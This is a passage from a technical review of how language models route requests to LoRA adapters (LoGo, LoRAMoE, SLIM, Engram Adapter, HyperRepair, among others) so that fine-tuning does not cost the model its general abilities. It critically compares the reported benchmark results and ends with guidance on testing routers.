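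With Llama 3.1 8B, LoGo beat the base model on average in all five groups of tasks, but it scored lower on some individual tasks. Accuracy dropped from 31.0% to 16.3% at judging whether a sentence answers a question, and from 35.3% to 27.3% at counting objects. When the researchers used only the strongest adapter for each request, the average fell below the base model's in three of the five groups, though in one of them by only 0.2 points.

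LoGo always activates 20 adapters, even if none of the 260 suits the request. Its signal is also limited because a large contribution isn't necessarily helpful. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the adapter added the same vector to the target input and to an unrelated one, so LoGo's signal would be identical for both. The researchers' mathematical argument uses the size of the contribution to bound how much the loss can change, but it doesn't determine whether the loss goes up or down. The researchers acknowledge that the chosen adapters may not be relevant when an input is very unlike the training data.

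The extra pass takes about 0.005 seconds per adapter, or 1.3 seconds for all 260, before the model writes anything. This delay is a small share of the total time for a long answer but a large share for a one-word label.

### Routing each token

A single request may need several adapters. Molavi and colleagues tested routers on prompts that each contained a maths problem and a yes-or-no reading question. None of the routers had been trained on such mixtures.

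| Router | Maths part | Reading part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per request | 61.6% | 63.9% | 62.7% |
| One adapter per token | 59.0% | 73.0% | 66.0% |

The classifier had to pick one adapter for both questions, and the reading question suffered. A router that chooses again at each token avoids this. In a layer with several adapters, called experts, it gives each expert i a score sᵢ based on the token's internal vector x. It keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer computes

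h = W₀x + Σ wᵢBᵢAᵢx, with wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Both sums cover only the experts in S, and Bᵢ here includes the scaling factor. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the top two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

In *MoLora*, Shah and Wagle (2026) used a router of this kind, a small two-layer network, with four rank-32 adapters for different types of reasoning. With these, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-8B on four reasoning tests. The learned router did as well as assigning the best adapter to each test by hand. But the tests covered the same types of reasoning as the adapters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the router protected the model's other abilities.

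When a router and its experts are trained together, an expert that does well early on gets more tokens, improves faster and so gets even more, while the others stay nearly unused. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use. If this loss is too strong, every expert receives a similar mixture of tokens and learns much the same thing, so routing adds parameters without keeping tasks apart. Using several experts also doesn't guarantee that the model retains its earlier abilities. In the 200-language experiments, the designs with routed experts lost reading comprehension just as plain LoRA did.

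### Choosing exactly one expert

An adapter trained at full strength has less effect when it is mixed in at a weight of, for example, 0.7, and its output is combined with another adapter's. Molavi and colleagues therefore used hard routing, which applies exactly one expert to each token at full strength.

A router that makes all-or-nothing choices is difficult to train because a tiny change in its scores usually leaves the top expert the same. The output then doesn't change, so gradient descent has no information about how to improve the router. The researchers used a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the all-or-nothing choice but computes the gradients as if the model had used the smooth probabilities.

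They trained each expert separately with reinforcement learning and then froze it. They trained the router on up to 1,000 answers per subject that the experts had generated. With the 3-billion-weight Llama, hard routing scored 72.1%. LoRA-Mixer, an existing method that also retrains the experts, scored 70.8% when it mixed two experts.

Molavi and colleagues argue that soft mixing often comes close to picking one expert. Their figures don't support this very well, because the larger of the two weights averaged about 0.71, so the other expert still made up nearly a third of the mixture.

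Their design has no way to bypass the experts, and they suggest adding one. A bypass alone wouldn't restore the base model, because the small adapter they also trained on the attention matrices acts on every token. With any token routing, a token that bypasses every adapter can still be affected by earlier tokens that didn't, because attention lets it use their vectors. The output is exactly the base model's only if the adapters are off for the entire text up to that point.

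### Separate experts for knowledge

In *LoRAMoE* (2023), Dou, Zhou and colleagues made the first prominent attempt to reduce forgetting with routed adapters. After finding that full fine-tuning on millions of instructions damaged Llama 2 7B's factual knowledge, they put six rank-4 experts in each feed-forward layer, three for questions about world knowledge and three for other tasks. The router gives every expert some weight on every token, so it can't switch them all off.

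To divide the work, the researchers labelled each training example as one type or the other and added a special balancing loss:

variance of Z / mean of Z

Each entry of Z is the total weight that an expert receives on an example, multiplied by 1.1 if their types match and 0.9 if they don't. Lowering the loss as printed gives less weight to the matching experts, although the paper describes the opposite effect. The loss is zero when all entries of Z are equal, which for a knowledge question means that each knowledge expert receives 15% of the weight and each of the others receives 18.3% (0.15 × 1.1 = 0.183 × 0.9). The researchers' code may differ from the formula.

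They trained on 3 million examples at a learning rate of 0.0002. The table shows accuracy on two tests of factual knowledge, with and without questions that overlapped with the training data.

| Test | Base | Plain LoRA | LoRAMoE, no special loss | LoRAMoE, special loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA, no overlap | 33.5 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 35.4 |
| Natural Questions | 18.5 | 16.2 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
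| Natural Questions, no overlap | 7.8 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 12.0 |

LoRAMoE beat the base model throughout, but its training data included knowledge questions, so its scores partly reflect what it learned from them. Without the overlapping questions, plain LoRA forgot almost nothing, and the special loss made LoRAMoE slightly worse. The results support using several experts on a broad mixture of tasks, but they don't show that LoRAMoE protects abilities missing from its training data.

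### An expert that does nothing

The weights in the routing formula always add up to 1, whatever the scores. Suppose an unfamiliar token gets scores of −8, −9, −10 and −11. These scores indicate that every expert is unsuitable, but the top two still get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, as they did with scores of 2 and 1.

An identity expert solves this. It adds nothing to the layer's output, so choosing it keeps the base model's result. With a score of 0, it doesn't make the top two in the first example, and in the second it gets a weight of 0.9997 while the best adapter gets 0.0003.

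*SLIM* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds eight adapters and two identity experts to each layer of an 8-billion-weight chat model. The router must still learn when to use the identity experts, but the training data contain only target tasks, so ordinary training gives it no examples of unrelated inputs.

SLIM therefore measures how far an input is from the training data. During training, it groups the inputs into clusters and records the centre and spread of each one. Afterwards, it finds the cluster nearest to each new input and calculates z, the average distance from the centre in standard deviations. It then adds

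1 / max(3 − z, 0.0001) − 1

to the score of each identity expert.

| Average distance z | Added to the identity expert's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 2.9 | +9 |
| 3 or more | +9,999 |

Inputs near the training data are slightly more likely to go through the adapters, and very distant inputs bypass them almost completely. An unrelated request would still activate the adapters if its internal vector were similar to those of the training data.

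Han and colleagues trained on three question-answering datasets and used MMLU as one of their tests of general ability. They built up the method in stages:

| Version | Target tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Routed adapters in attention and feed-forward layers | 78.0 | 55.4 |
| The same, with identity experts | 76.9 | 56.4 |
| Routed adapters in feed-forward layers only | 77.8 | 57.7 |
| Feed-forward only, with identity experts and the distance rule | 79.5 | 60.3 |
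| The same, with random masking | 80.2 | 65.8 |

Identity experts alone added only 1 point on MMLU. Together with the distance rule, they added 2.6 points to the feed-forward version. The largest improvement, 5.5 points, came from random masking, which sets some rows and columns of the adapter matrices to zero. The method doesn't scale up the remaining values, so masking weakens the adapters on every input. Much of SLIM's benefit may therefore come from weakening the adapters, which developers could also do with a smaller scaling factor.

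The full SLIM method scored 76.1% on school maths problems, while a plain rank-128 adapter scored 0%. The zero suggests that the plain adapter had poor training settings, so the comparison probably exaggerates SLIM's benefit. The researchers' table of general scores omits the original model, so it doesn't show how much general ability the model lost with SLIM, though they acknowledge a slight loss.

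### Routing by type of token

Routing is much easier when a fixed rule can identify the target inputs. In *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities*, Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues (2025) taught a text model to generate images. Their model represents an image as a series of special tokens, so the software can always distinguish image tokens from text tokens. They applied rank-64 adapters in the attention layers only to the image tokens, a method known as partial LoRA.

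The base model was a version of Llama 2 7B whose feed-forward layers had been split into experts. Training used 7.5 million captioned images and a learning rate that fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002. The text score is the average of nine tests, and a lower image score is better.

| Model | Text | Image score (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.47 | – |
| LoRA on all tokens | 45.12 | 12.58 |
| LoRA on image tokens only | 60.33 | 12.57 |

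The rule cut the average loss on text from 15.35 points to 0.14 without making the images worse. (The paper gives these losses as percentages, but they are points.) The adapters can't have caused the remaining 0.14, because they never act on a text-only test. The researchers also trained the model's feed-forward experts and their router, which text tokens use. That training or random error could explain the remaining loss.

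This is the strongest result for selective activation in this section, but it depends on an unusually clear boundary. Shah and Wagle describe the same kind of rule for any model that gives text, image and audio tokens separate ranges of numbers. The software only has to check which range a token's number is in. Different subjects don't have separate ranges. Shah and Wagle point out that the word "function" has the same token number in code, mathematics and ordinary prose.

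### Conditional memory adapters

Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, used short sequences of words as the signal instead. Their Engram Adapter is a set of memory tables attached to four layers of a frozen Qwen3 model, in place of a LoRA adapter. At each token, it does the following:

1. It takes three short sequences: the last two tokens, the last three, and the three just before the current token.
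2. Four formulas convert each sequence into positions in the tables. During training, the adapter marks every position it uses.
3. If training used all four positions, the adapter retrieves the vectors stored there. Otherwise, it ignores the sequence.
4. A learned gate, between 0 and 1, scales the result. The adapter multiplies it by 0.2 and adds it to the model's internal vector.

Unrelated text can still activate the adapter, although requiring four matches should make this rare. If training had filled half of the table and the formulas were independent, an unknown sequence would match all four positions by chance 6.25% of the time. But the formulas weren't independent, and different subjects share many common phrases. In the two pairings of adapter and unrelated test with the most activation, 26% to 28% of tokens activated the adapter.

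Even so, it changed the internal vectors by only about 0.08% of their size on average. Hou and Wang partly attribute this to the gate, but the gate's average value on the activated tokens was 0.64 to 0.69, so it removed only about a third of the signal. The fixed factor of 0.2 and the small size of the retrieved signal must explain much of why the change was so small.

Small internal changes still affected some answers. With the adapter for news articles active, 3.80% of the answers to 4,183 medical questions went from right to wrong and 3.75% went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, although about 1 in 13 answers changed.

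The main comparison used Qwen3-8B adapters trained on 10,000 news articles, with one run per method. The LegalBench score is an average over 12 of the benchmark's legal tasks.

| Method | News (target) | Medicine | Science | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.5% | 55.5% | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.0001 | 90.3% | 57.9% | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00001 | 87.0% | 57.3% | 89.7% | 61.1% |
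| LoRA, learning rate 0.000001 | 82.2% | 53.6% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Engram Adapter | 86.5% | 56.8% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

The most useful comparison is between the Engram Adapter and LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, because they learned the target task almost equally well. The Engram Adapter scored 11.4 points higher on LegalBench. This is good evidence that selective activation can protect an ability better than a lower learning rate, at least in this case. However, on the smaller Qwen3-4B, with 1,000 news articles, a rank-32 LoRA adapter did about as well as the Engram Adapter on unrelated tests and better on the target task.

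Routing may have been easier because every news prompt ended with the same instruction to choose the article's category. The adapter looks up short sequences of tokens, so it may have been responding to this instruction and not the news content. If so, it might not activate when a user words the request differently. Testing with reworded instructions would show how much the adapter depends on the exact wording.

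The Engram Adapter also made Qwen3-4B about 22% slower at generating text, though the researchers expect that better-optimised software would reduce this.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

The methods so far switch an adapter on when it helps. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the adapter on and switch on a correction when it does harm. A small side network reads the adapted model's internal vectors and calculates the correction, c. Just before the output layer, the final vector h becomes

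h + λc

The gate λ depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts, where the side network also learns from correct answers, and towards 0 on prompts from the adapter's domain. When λ is 0, the adapted model's answer stays the same.

Training a side network for every new adapter would take a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates the side network's weights. For each new adapter, they run 150 general prompts through the base model and the adapted one, and record how the internal vectors differ in each layer. The hypernetwork generates a side network from these differences in a single step and needs no examples from the adapter's domain.

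Tang and colleagues used 12 LoRA adapters for each of two base models. In the main test, the hypernetwork learned from nine and repaired the other three. The repaired models kept 99.5% of the adapted models' average score on their own domains and reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score. The adapted models were already at about 82% of that general score before the repair, so the repair added about 11 percentage points. The averages below come from the 15 general test scores in the paper.

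| Base model | No adapter | Adapter on | Adapter on, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

The repair recovered about three fifths of the loss overall, but much less on some abilities. An adapter for classifying voice commands cut Qwen's score on MBPP, a set of Python problems, from 63.8% to 0%, and the repair raised it to only 23.2%. This is hard to see in the average, partly because the repaired Qwen models beat the base model on many multiple-choice tests.

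The gate matters here too, because applying the correction to every prompt raised the average on general tasks further but lowered performance on the adapter's own task.

With an attached adapter, a simpler option is to turn the adapter off whenever HyperRepair's gate, which already has to separate general prompts from domain prompts, recognises a general one. That would restore the base model completely on those prompts. HyperRepair is more useful when the fine-tuning is merged into the weights and there isn't enough memory to run a separate copy of the base model.

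### Testing a router

Developers should test a router on requests that none of its adapters trained on. High accuracy on the adapters' own subjects, like the 99.7% from the five-subject classifier, doesn't show that the router will leave other requests alone. A useful test set would include:

- ordinary requests for all the abilities that matter, including other languages and refusals
- near misses, such as a request to translate a news article when the adapter sorts news by topic
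- target requests in unusual wording
- requests that combine the target task with something else

Developers should report the activation rate on target requests separately from the false activation rate. A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a router that always activates the adapter is right 95% of the time if 95% of the test requests are on target. For a soft router, which can activate an adapter weakly, developers should also measure how many answers change. The Engram Adapter activated on over a quarter of unrelated tokens but had little effect on accuracy.

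Every test needs the base model's score as a baseline, because a router can beat an always-on adapter and still do worse than no adapter. Running each test with the adapter always on and with a perfect router, which uses the correct label for every request, shows how much of the possible benefit the real router achieves.

Finding rare routing mistakes takes many test requests. If a router makes no false activations on 300 unrelated requests, the true rate could still be about 1%. Developers also need to repeat the tests whenever they add an adapter, because the router may start sending requests to the new adapter that it used to route correctly.
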